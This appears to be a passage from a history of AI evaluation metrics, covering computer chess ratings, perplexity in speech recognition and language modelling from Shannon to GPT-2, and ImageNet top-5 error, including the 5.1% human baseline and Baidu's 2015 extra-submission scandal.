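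The rating itself has a good defence, because it predicted the results of games, as it was meant to, about as well for machines as for people, apart from special cases like Levy's. Programs gained points by playing better chess, not by some trick, and strong players lost to them. The weak step was to infer that a machine that plays chess well also thinks well. The rating committee never made that inference. It came from a much older belief that chess is the summit of human intellect, which AI researchers had good reason to encourage.

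Chess also had more to offer than Ensmenger could see in 2011, when he wrote that computer chess had had no second act and that the best Go programs were still at amateur level. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players. A year later, the company's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and defeated Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero still searched a tree of moves, but a trained neural network guided the search, which is close to what Shannon had wanted.

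### Two pools that no longer meet

Programs now play their rated games almost entirely against other programs. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published a rating list since the 1980s, and a group of volunteers has run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) since the mid-2000s. Both apply Elo's principles to thousands of games played under fixed conditions. The best programs on the CCRL list are rated above 3600. The highest FIDE rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014.

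SSDF ratings and human ratings come from separate pools, so subtracting one from the other is not a reliable way to compare a program with a person. The SSDF originally tied its list to human ratings through a few hundred games between computers and Swedish tournament players around 1990. Since then, new programs have earned their ratings against older programs, so any error in the earlier ratings carries over to the later ones. In 2000 the SSDF decided that its ratings had drifted too high relative to human ratings and took 100 points off every program, which left the ranking and the predicted results between programs unchanged.

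A rating point may also represent a different gap in strength between programs than between people. If programs resemble one another more than they resemble people, a new version that searches slightly deeper can beat its predecessor heavily, as Belle's deeper versions did, but gain far less against a human. Draws have the opposite effect, narrowing the rating gaps between programs. The best programs rarely lose from an equal position, so testers often start games from openings that favour one side, and the choice of openings then affects how far apart the ratings are. Each rating list also sets its own conventions for hardware and thinking time.

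Only new games between people and programs could reconnect the two rating pools, and there is little reason to play them. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to Deep Fritz by 4 to 2, and serious matches without a handicap largely stopped after that. If the two scales lined up, a player rated 2850 should score about 1.3 points in 100 games against a program rated 3600, the equivalent of two or three draws. To test that prediction, one of the best players in the world would have to play several hundred games and would lose nearly all of them.

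## Perplexity as a speech recognition statistic, 1977 to 2019

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon worked out a way to measure how predictable written English is. He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter, and to keep guessing each character until they got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the person guessed 79 on the first attempt and needed more than five attempts for only eight.

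Shannon wanted the answer in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 27 characters were equally likely, identifying the next one would take log₂ 27, or 4.76 bits. Allowing for how often each letter occurs lowers the figure to 4.03, and allowing for common pairs and triples lowers it to 3.32 and then to about 3.1. Nobody had frequency tables for much longer strings, but English speakers know a great deal about those frequencies without having counted them, so Shannon used the guesser in place of the tables.

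Shannon imagined that the guesser had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of guess numbers, the twin could rebuild the whole passage, so the list contains the same information as the text. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list can be recorded in much less space. When the guesser had seen the previous 100 letters, 80 out of 100 first guesses were right, and Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. This estimate depended on the guesser's skill, since a poor guesser would have made English look less predictable than it is.

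### IBM's measure of a difficult task

IBM took up speech recognition in the early 1970s for an odd reason. Frederick Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company feared computers would soon be fast enough for every existing purpose, and somebody suggested that recognising speech would use up plenty of computing. Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group in 1972. It treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Given a recording A, the program looks for the string of words W that maximises

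P(A | W) × P(W).

An acoustic model estimates the first factor, how likely those words are to produce that sound, and a language model estimates the second, how likely anyone is to say those words.

DARPA, then called ARPA, had been funding other speech recognisers since 1971. Each group tested its program on its own small artificial language. IBM's first language, the New Raleigh grammar, generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." A program that gets 5% of words wrong in an easy language may be worse than one that gets 10% wrong in a hard one, so comparing the groups required a measure of difficulty. ARPA's groups used the branching factor, the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence.

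In a conference abstract of 1977, Jelinek, Robert Mercer, Lalit Bahl and James Baker argued that the branching factor was misleading and proposed perplexity instead. In a made-up language where every command is "show" followed by one of 100 ship names, the branching factor is (1 + 100)/2, or 50.5. A language with 10 choices for each of two words has a branching factor of only 10, but it also allows 100 sentences. Perplexity is 10 for both, because it averages the logarithms of the choices. The abstract gave figures for three real tasks.

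| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Raleigh grammar | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| Carnegie Mellon, AIX05 grammar | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |
| IBM, text of laser patents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |

Carnegie Mellon's task was nearly five times as hard as IBM's Raleigh task by branching factor, but slightly easier by perplexity. Jelinek later remembered the perplexities as 7 for IBM and 2 for ARPA's language, a much wider gap than the group had published. The new measure suited IBM because it made a rival's success look less impressive, but the arithmetic was sound. A 1997 handbook on Bielefeld University's website repeats the point that some early thousand-word tasks were easier than recognising spoken digits, where any of ten words can come next.

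According to the abstract, perplexity also had weaknesses. An obvious one is that it ignores sound. A choice between "ship" and "chip" counts the same as a choice between "ship" and "Galveston", although a recogniser is likely to confuse only the first pair.

### From the task to the model

The designers of an artificial grammar know the probability of every sentence, so its perplexity is a fact about the task, but nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in a patent or a business letter. By Jelinek's account, the IBM group gave up artificial grammars around 1978 and began to work on sentences from the company's own correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The group estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting how often each three-word sequence occurred in a collection of text. Many sensible sequences never occurred, so the group blended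 in the counts for pairs and single words to avoid treating those sequences as impossible.

From then on, researchers could calculate perplexity only by way of a model. They started with the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average surprise at each word:

L = −(1/N) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)].

Here N is the number of words, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is 2 to the power L if the logarithms are in base 2, or e to the power L if they are natural logarithms, and the result is the same either way.

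If a model gives the four words of "the ship left port" probabilities of 1/8, 1/128, 1/16 and 1/4, their surprises in base 2 are 3, 7, 4 and 2 bits, which add up to 16. The loss is 16/4, or 4 bits per word, and the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it faced 16 equally likely words at each step. A model that doubled all four probabilities would have a perplexity of 8. If the first model had instead given "ship" a probability of only 1/2,048, that one change would have doubled its perplexity to 32.

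Outside speech recognition, the loss also measures how well a model can compress text. Two people with copies of the same model could use its predictions to compress a text, much as Shannon's twins could, and the loss is very nearly the number of bits per word they would have to send.

Over a long text, the loss is the sum of the text's entropy, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model, and a nonnegative penalty for the model's mistakes. Researchers can therefore use the loss to compare how hard different texts are for one model, or how well different models predict one text. The second use, in which a lower loss means a better model, eventually became dominant. At IBM, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, proposed the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American prose, as a standard text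 for measuring progress in language modelling. They reached 1.75 bits per character and hoped that others would steadily lower the figure.

Their result looks worse than Shannon's upper bound of 1.3, but their model had to predict capitals, digits and punctuation as well as letters and spaces. Changing the unit also changes the figures for the example sentence, even though the model predicts it equally well each time. The sentence has 18 characters including spaces, so the same 16 bits come to 0.89 bits per character and a perplexity of 1.85. If a program splits one of the words in two and counts five pieces, the perplexity is 9.2.

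Perplexity also depends on the vocabulary. Many researchers replaced rare words with a single marker for "unknown word", which is easier to predict than the words themselves. If "ship" were one of them and the model gave the marker a probability of 1/16, perplexity would fall from 16 to 9.5, though the model would no longer be predicting "ship" itself. The choice of text also affects perplexity. Shannon noted that people were generally somewhat worse at guessing newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than ordinary literary prose. Readers therefore learn little from a perplexity of 20 unless they also know the text, the vocabulary and the unit.

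### Pierce's attack and DARPA's answer

John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, did more than anyone to make American funders suspicious of language research. He chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences formed in 1964 at the request of the National Science Foundation's director. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. When Nelson (1967) covered the report in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects. The government then stopped funding such work, although the committee had also recommended basic research on language with computers.

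Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, which Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) quotes at length. He wrote that the field attracted funders much as schemes for turning water into gasoline would, and that most of its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". His more serious complaint was that a typical project was "an experience, not an experiment", because it built an elaborate system at great expense and produced no clear knowledge.

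Pierce also made the scientific argument that people follow speech largely by guessing what the speaker is likely to say, so a machine that typed out general conversation would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. In *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Furui (2015) recounts Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot. Furui adds that Bell Laboratories stopped its recognition research for several years. IBM's group carried on, and its language model was a crude attempt to automate the guessing that Pierce thought essential.

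In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA. Church (2017) writes in *Emerging trends* that only a programme built around evaluation could have been funded in America at the time. Wayne answered Pierce with the common task method, which used shared data and automatic scoring. The National Bureau of Standards, a neutral body renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, ran the tests. According to slides from the Linguistic Data Consortium, *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), participants also had to explain their methods to DARPA and to one another when the results came out.

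An episode from the 1960s shows why shared data mattered. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Laboratories researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Another team had reported that its method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but the method recognised only 19.6% of those in the new collection. Highleyman mailed copies of the data to anyone who asked, but warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard.

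DARPA's first shared speech task, Resource Management, consisted of questions and commands about naval ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" Researchers at BBN, Texas Instruments and SRI, three of the agency's contractors, designed the data with the standards bureau. The score was the word error rate, the number of words a program substitutes, drops or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If a program turns "how many ships were in Galveston" into "how many chips in Galveston", it has made two errors in six words, or 33%. Researchers still used perplexity for its original purpose, to describe the task.

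Funders gained figures they could check without relying on the engineers' own accounts. Liberman thinks the most important benefit may have been proof of gradual progress, which justified steady funding for decades before the technology had a major commercial use. The method also made it easier for new groups to enter, and Orr and Kang report that some laboratories took part without DARPA money. Researchers were less pleased at first, and one compared the constant testing to being back in first grade. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but had become the norm ten years later.

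All this fits Porter's argument that distrusted experts adopt strict numerical rules. But the score was also closely tied to the purpose of the work, since someone dictating a letter wants the right words on the page. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) stresses that DARPA's method was meant for narrow, practical tasks of this kind. Perplexity had no such direct connection to what a user wants, so researchers had to find out whether lower perplexity meant fewer errors.

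### Perplexity and recognition errors

In early results, recognition errors fell along with perplexity. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* give figures from Kai-Fu Lee's 1988 experiments on Resource Management, a task with a 997-word vocabulary. With no language model, any word could follow any other, and Lee's recogniser got 29.4% of words wrong. A list of permitted word pairs cut perplexity from 997 to about 60 and the error rate to 6.3%. Adding probabilities for the pairs lowered perplexity to about 20 and the error rate to 4.2%. The task stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the language model.

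Perplexity was a much poorer guide across tasks. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a summary from the speech research institute ISIP, lists typical results from around 2000.

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 11 | 11 | about 0% |
| Spoken letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Air travel questions | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
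| *Wall Street Journal* text | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

Perplexity had failed fairly clearly at its original purpose, which was to measure the difficulty of a task. Conversation had about half the perplexity of newspaper text but twice the errors, because people talking to each other run words together and leave sounds out. Spoken letters had lower perplexity than naval questions but were harder to recognize, because "B", "D" and "E" sound alike.

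Perplexity might still have been a good way to compare language models on a single task. Stanley Chen, Douglas Beeferman and Ronald Rosenfeld of Carnegie Mellon tested this in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998). They built more than thirty varied language models and compared each model's perplexity with the word error rate it produced in a recogniser. Some were n-gram models, which predict a word from the last few words, as IBM's had done. Among n-gram models trained on the same kind of material as the test, perplexity tracked the error rate very closely. The relation was much less reliable when they included other types of model.

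Perplexity uses only the probability of the correct word, while a recogniser also has to reject the alternatives. Suppose a speaker says "port" and the recording could equally well be "fort". One model gives "port" a probability of 1/4 and "fort" 1/2, and another gives them 1/10 and 1/100. The first model has the better perplexity on this word, but a recogniser that uses it will write "fort".

Chen and colleagues tried to improve on perplexity, in one case by generating artificial sets of confusable words to imitate a recogniser's choices. Their new measures did better than perplexity when the models were of mixed types. But they concluded that no measure they tried, including their own, predicted error rates accurately enough to replace a test with a real recogniser.

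Later work found more support for perplexity. In 2002 Dietrich Klakow and Jochen Peters took measurement error into account and found no evidence against a power law, in which a given percentage cut in perplexity brings a roughly constant, smaller percentage cut in errors. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* also shows errors rising smoothly with a language model's entropy when the rest of the recogniser stays the same. Perplexity therefore tracked recognition errors, but only among similar models on the same task. Researchers kept using it beyond those conditions because anyone with a text file could calculate it, without recordings or a recogniser.

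### Shared texts without speech

Large collections of text were expensive, and Jelinek helped researchers share them. In 1987 he visited DARPA to argue for a national collection. He thought a university should hold it, because owners of text would charge a rich company like IBM too much. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which distributed the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure the university's researchers had marked by hand.

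The treebank's purpose was to train and test programs that analyse grammar, but language modellers began to use its *Wall Street Journal* text to calculate perplexity scores. From about 2010, most of them used a version that Tomáš Mikolov had prepared, with under a million words of training text and a vocabulary of 10,000. It had no capitals or punctuation, and it replaced every number with one symbol and every rare word with another. These changes make the text easier to predict. Later researchers kept these rules, which no standards body had chosen, so that they could compare their scores with earlier ones.

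On this version, a good five-word n-gram model had a perplexity of about 141, and by 2017 the best neural networks were below 60. Some of that progress came from careful tuning rather than the new designs promoted in papers. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom showed in 2017 that a standard type of network, when properly tuned, beat several newer designs on the same text.

In 2013 Google researchers released a much larger test, the One Billion Word Benchmark, made from news text with shuffled sentences and a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words. Their n-gram baseline had a perplexity of 67.6, and a combination of models reduced it by 35%. The same improvement was only 10% in bits per word, so reporting it as perplexity made it look more than three times as large. In 2016 Stephen Merity and colleagues at Salesforce published WikiText, made from good-quality Wikipedia articles. It kept capitals,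 punctuation and numbers, and left the articles whole so that models could use context from many sentences earlier.

By 2019, many people working on perplexity had no speech recogniser in mind. That February, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a neural network trained on millions of web pages to predict text. The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, opened its results with scores on established language modelling tests. GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight datasets, although unlike earlier record holders it had not trained on the tests' own training texts.

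| Test text | Previous best | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 46.5 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-2 (perplexity) | 39.1 | 18.3 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 21.8 | 42.2 |
| text8 (bits per character) | 1.08 | 0.98 |

The old conventions still affected the results. OpenAI's researchers used automatic rules to undo some of the odd formatting in the test texts, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, more than its lead on WikiText-103. They partly attributed its poor result on One Billion Word to the shuffling of the sentences, which removes the long passages that GPT-2 was good at using. The large gains on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 are harder to attribute to the formatting rules.

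The text8 test resembles Shannon's experiment in using only 26 letters and the space, and GPT-2's score of 0.98 bits per character falls inside his range of 0.6 to 1.3. The two figures do not establish whether GPT-2 predicted English as well as a person did, because text8 comes from Wikipedia, Shannon's samples came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and GPT-2 could use much more than 100 letters of preceding text.

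Besides reporting good prediction, OpenAI's researchers made the larger claim that a model which learns to predict sufficiently varied text will begin to learn the tasks that appear in it, such as translating or answering questions. The evidence for this was mixed. GPT-2 answered questions about a passage roughly as well as some systems trained for the purpose, but its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. That same year, Church and Hestness already counted GPT-2 among the new general-purpose models of language. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published curves of the same loss against model size, data and computing power, which they called scaling laws.

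## ImageNet top-5 error and the claim of human-level vision

The neural networks that set perplexity records in the late 2010s owed much of their popularity to an image-recognition contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The organisers ranked systems by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is missing from a system's five best guesses. In 2012 three researchers from the University of Toronto entered a neural network and beat the next team by almost ten percentage points. Within two years nearly every entrant used neural networks. In early 2015 Microsoft and Google both reported errors below 5.1%, which they took to be the human error rate. That figure came from one graduate student, who had spent roughly 25 hours labelling 1,500 photographs.

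### Building ImageNet

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 and later moved it to Stanford. Her group wanted photographs for most of the nouns in English. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms into concepts and files each concept under a broader one, so that "German shepherd" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". They typed each concept's name into image search engines. To get more results, they added broader terms, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

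Many of the candidate images showed the wrong thing, so people had to check them. The ImageNet team's slides from 2017 describe a first plan that relied on students. There were 40,000 concepts with 10,000 candidate images each, and a person can check about two images a second. Even if only two people checked each image, their work would add up to more than twelve years without a break. The team turned instead to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for small payments.

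In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how workers labelled the images. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with the definition of one concept and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the concept. Several workers judged each image, and the team kept it if enough of them agreed. The number of votes required depended on the concept, since people agree more readily about cats than about Burmese cats. By August 2014 ImageNet held about 14.2 million images under 21,841 concepts.

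Workers answered yes or no to whether a photograph showed the object named in the search query, rather than naming the object themselves. If a search for "computer mouse" returned a photograph of a crowded desk, and there was a mouse on the desk, the whole photograph was labeled "computer mouse."

### A thousand classes and five guesses

The ImageNet contest began in 2010, modelled on a European contest called PASCAL VOC. It had 1,000 classes of object, compared with 20 in PASCAL VOC. The organisers wanted systems that could estimate the content of photographs, so that computers could search and annotate them. In the first year they drew the classes at random from the concepts then available and removed the obscure ones by hand. No class could contain another, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both be classes.

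In 2011 the organizers of the ImageNet challenge changed 321 classes, partly because a new task required systems to draw a box around the object, which is hard to do for a class such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and they have kept the same list since. As a result, about one in eight classes on the field's standard test of vision is a dog breed.

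Each team received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and another 50,000, called the validation set, for checking its progress. The organisers tested the entries on 100,000 further images whose labels they kept secret.

Labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so each image has one label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. Nothing in the photograph indicates which of the two a system should name. They therefore allowed each system five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the label.

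*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabels the validation set. One photograph has the official label "computer mouse". The relabelling also found a desk, a computer keyboard, a space bar, a cellular telephone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet classes. Suppose three systems guess as follows.

| System | First guess | Other four guesses | Top-1 | Top-5 |
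|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | computer mouse | keyboard, desk, space bar, telephone | correct | correct |
| B | keyboard | desk, computer mouse, telephone, space bar | wrong | correct |
| C | desk | keyboard, telephone, window shade, T-shirt | wrong | wrong |

Top-1 error counts only the first guess, so it penalises system B for naming the keyboard before the mouse. The top-5 rule corrects that, but system C still fails under both rules even though all five things it named are in the picture. The top-5 rule is also lenient when a photograph shows only one object, because a system that sees a single terrier can list five breeds of terrier without having to choose.

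In the early contests the organisers also calculated top-1 error and a hierarchical error, which treated mistaking one breed of dog for another as less serious than mistaking a dog for a container ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, the simplest. This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on an arbitrary scoring rule, although the size of the score did. One of the best systems of 2018 had a top-5 error of about 4% and a top-1 error of 17%.

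### The 2012 result

The winning error rates below are for systems trained only on the contest's own images. The classes changed in 2011 and 2012, so the first two figures are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, University of Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
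| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Third Research Institute, Chinese Ministry of Public Security | 3.0% |
| 2017 | Momenta and University of Oxford | 2.3% |

In 2012, Toronto's best entry had an error of 15.3%, and the second-place team had 26.2%. People often describe this as a drop from 26% to 15%, but Toronto's best entry had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. The fair comparison is between 26.2% and the 16.4% that Toronto achieved without them.

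Most earlier entrants had described small patches of an image using rules that researchers designed, such as counting the edges that ran in each direction. Their programs learned only how to sort these descriptions into classes. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used a convolutional neural network, which also learns the descriptions. It passes small grids of numbers, called weights, across the image, and each grid responds to a pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into textures and parts of objects. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts all 60 million of its weights to reduce its mistakes on the labelled images. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, but before ImageNet few researchers had so many labelled images, or graphics processors fast enough to learn from them.

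The size of the gap made the result hard to dismiss. The teams in second, third and fourth place, including the previous year's winner, Xerox, were within one percentage point of each other. The winning error had fallen by only 2.4 points the year before. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the test images to test for luck, Toronto's error stayed between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%. Toronto also won the contest's other main task, which required systems to locate the object. Researchers who distrusted neural networks could not easily blame the data or the scoring, since every team had used the same images and nobody had seen the test labels.

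In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and most of them used convolutional networks. The winner, Clarifai, was a new company. Google, which had bought the three Toronto researchers' company, DNNResearch, won the 2014 contest with a deeper network called GoogLeNet. *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), a post on the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's blog, describes companies "massively" redirecting their investment towards the technique. Google and Facebook were among the contest's sponsors, and in 2014 NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors, provided computing power to the participants.

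All this made ImageNet convenient for the companies, which gained a free dataset, an automatic score and a ranking they could advertise. But convenience does not explain the gap in 2012, which appeared before any large company had much at stake in neural networks. Money did influence later scores. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites an estimate that the amount of computation explains 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. It also calculates, from the record of two computer vision tasks, that US productivity growth could nearly double if deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, spread throughout research and development. This is a large extrapolation from vision contests, where the goal is fixed and a computer can score each attempt immediately.

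### The person behind the 5.1%

When GoogLeNet reached an error of 6.7% in 2014, Andrej Karpathy wondered how well people would do. He was a doctoral student at Stanford and shared an office with the organisers. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the web page he built, which showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each. The user could scroll or search the list and had to choose five classes.

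Labelling the images was much harder than Karpathy expected. He considered using Mechanical Turk workers or paid undergraduates, then organised a labelling party for the experts in his laboratory. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100 candidates per image, but his colleagues still overlooked classes and had error rates of up to 13–15%. He eventually did the work himself, practising on 500 validation images and then labelling 1,500 test images at about one a minute, although some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes each.

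Karpathy's error was 5.1%, or about 76 mistakes, and GoogLeNet's on the same images was 6.8%, or about 102. A second person, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of that person's mistakes came from failing to notice that the right class was on the list.

| | Practice images | Test images | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
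| Karpathy | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

Karpathy and GoogLeNet had similar error rates, but the kinds of mistake they made are more informative. Karpathy mostly lacked knowledge of dogs and of ImageNet. Of his 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar species or breeds, 18 from not knowing or forgetting that a class existed, and 4 from having seen too few examples to know how much a class could vary. About two-thirds of his errors thus reflected how well he had studied the list. GoogLeNet made only 7 mistakes between similar species, but it failed to recognise things that people see easily. It made 22 errors on small or thin objects and 6 on drawings, toys and statues, none of which gave Karpathy trouble. It also failed on 13 photographs whose owners had applied colour filters.

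The comparison supported the specific claim that by 2014 a program could sort web photographs into 1,000 fixed categories almost as accurately as a diligent person who had studied the categories. This was remarkable progress from three years earlier, when the best error rate had been 26%. The comparison was poor evidence about vision in general, because the test did not measure whether a program could tell how many people were in a picture, what they were doing, or what was behind the furniture.

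### From one annotator to "human-level"

In February 2015 Microsoft researchers published *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*. They reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and took human error to be 5.1%, citing Russakovsky and colleagues. A few days later Google researchers reported 4.8% and wrote that they had exceeded the accuracy of human raters.

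An error of 4.94% corresponds to 74 mistakes in 1,500 images, only two fewer than Karpathy made. With a sample of that size, chance alone could easily put his rate anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The machine's figure also came from the full set of 100,000 test images, and GoogLeNet's results suggest that Karpathy's sample was slightly harder than average.

Karpathy updated his post that month. He was astonished at the progress, but objected that "Human accuracy is not a point," since it depends on people's effort and expertise. His colleagues, who had little training and less patience, had error rates of up to 15%, and he guessed that a group of dedicated experts might reach 3%. There was already some evidence for this. Of the 204 images that two annotators had both labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. The Microsoft researchers also cautioned in the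 body of their paper that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects.

Other accounts of the number left out these qualifications. Karpathy's labelling page attributed the 5.1% to "our best annotators", in the plural. Microsoft announced that its system had for the first time surpassed people's ability to classify the objects in the challenge. In May, *MIT Technology Review* described 5.1% as average human performance, although it was the best result of the few people who had tried, and no one else had practised as much. The White House's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, used the contest to show how the pace of progress had surprised experts. It gave the human error rate as 5%, by one measure of error, and the best AI result as 26%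 in 2011 and 3.5% in 2015.

The machine figures in that report were accurate and the progress was real, but the 5% figure was weak because it turned a rate of progress into the crossing of a human-level threshold. Forecasters used the threshold too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* relies on the same experiment to measure how quickly machines went from poor to excellent human performance. If the second annotator's 12.0% marks the bottom of the range and Karpathy's 5.1% the top, the crossing took less than two years, from Clarifai's 11.7% in late 2013 to Microsoft's 4.94% in early 2015. But the second annotator might well have done much better after another 400 practice images, which would have narrowed the range and shortened the crossing time.

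### Baidu's extra submissions

ImageNet's server stayed open all year so that researchers could test new systems on the secret labels. The organisers allowed each team two submissions a week, to stop researchers from tuning their systems to the test. They wrote in 2014 that they had never had a problem with researchers abusing the server.

In May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu reported an error of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. Slashdot's *Baidu Forced To Withdraw Last Month's ImageNet Test Results* (2015) quotes a Baidu scientist as saying that the company was "now leading the race in computer intelligence". ImageNet's creators had presented it as a database for assessing accuracy, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2026), and had never said that it measured intelligence. The paper adds that researchers only later began to describe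 benchmarks as measures of intelligence. Baidu's statement suggests that companies were already doing so.

The organisers soon discovered that a Baidu team had been using at least 30 accounts. According to ImageNet (2015), the team made at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 over five days in March. The submission limit would have allowed about 48 for the whole period.

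Extra test results could help a team through luck alone. Suppose a team tests 200 equally good versions of a system on 100,000 images. Luck would typically move an error rate near 4.7% up or down by about 0.07 percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would appear about 0.18 points better than it was, three-quarters of Baidu's lead over Google. Versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual benefit was probably smaller. The organisers also pointed out that a team could use the extra results to decide which ideas to develop further, and so gradually fit its work to the test images.

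The organisers asked Baidu not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu later dismissed him, as Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. *MIT Technology Review* called the episode machine learning's "first cheating scandal". The Conversation's *AI 'cheating' scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* (2015) repeats the phrase but objects to the idea of research as a sport.

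This is a plain example of reactivity. The difference between Baidu and Google was 240 photographs in 100,000, too small for users to notice. It was worth cheating for because, as ImageNet observed in its first notice about the affair, new results attracted attention from industry and the popular press. Law school deans felt the same pressure over small differences in rank.

Baidu's case also raised the question of whether the whole field had become better at the validation images than at photographs in general, without anyone breaking a rule. The labels for these images were public, and for years thousands of researchers had been trying ideas on the same 50,000 images and publishing the ones that worked.

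### New photographs, same ranking

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set, following the original method as closely as they could. They collected photographs from Flickr, which had supplied many of the originals, and kept only those uploaded in a similar period. They gave Mechanical Turk workers almost the same instructions as before, showed them a mix of new and original images, and recorded the share of workers who said each image belonged to the class. They then chose 10,000 new images whose shares matched those of the originals, and removed incorrect ones by hand.

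Every system did worse on the new images. The figures are top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the system's first guess matches the label.

| System | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (2018) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
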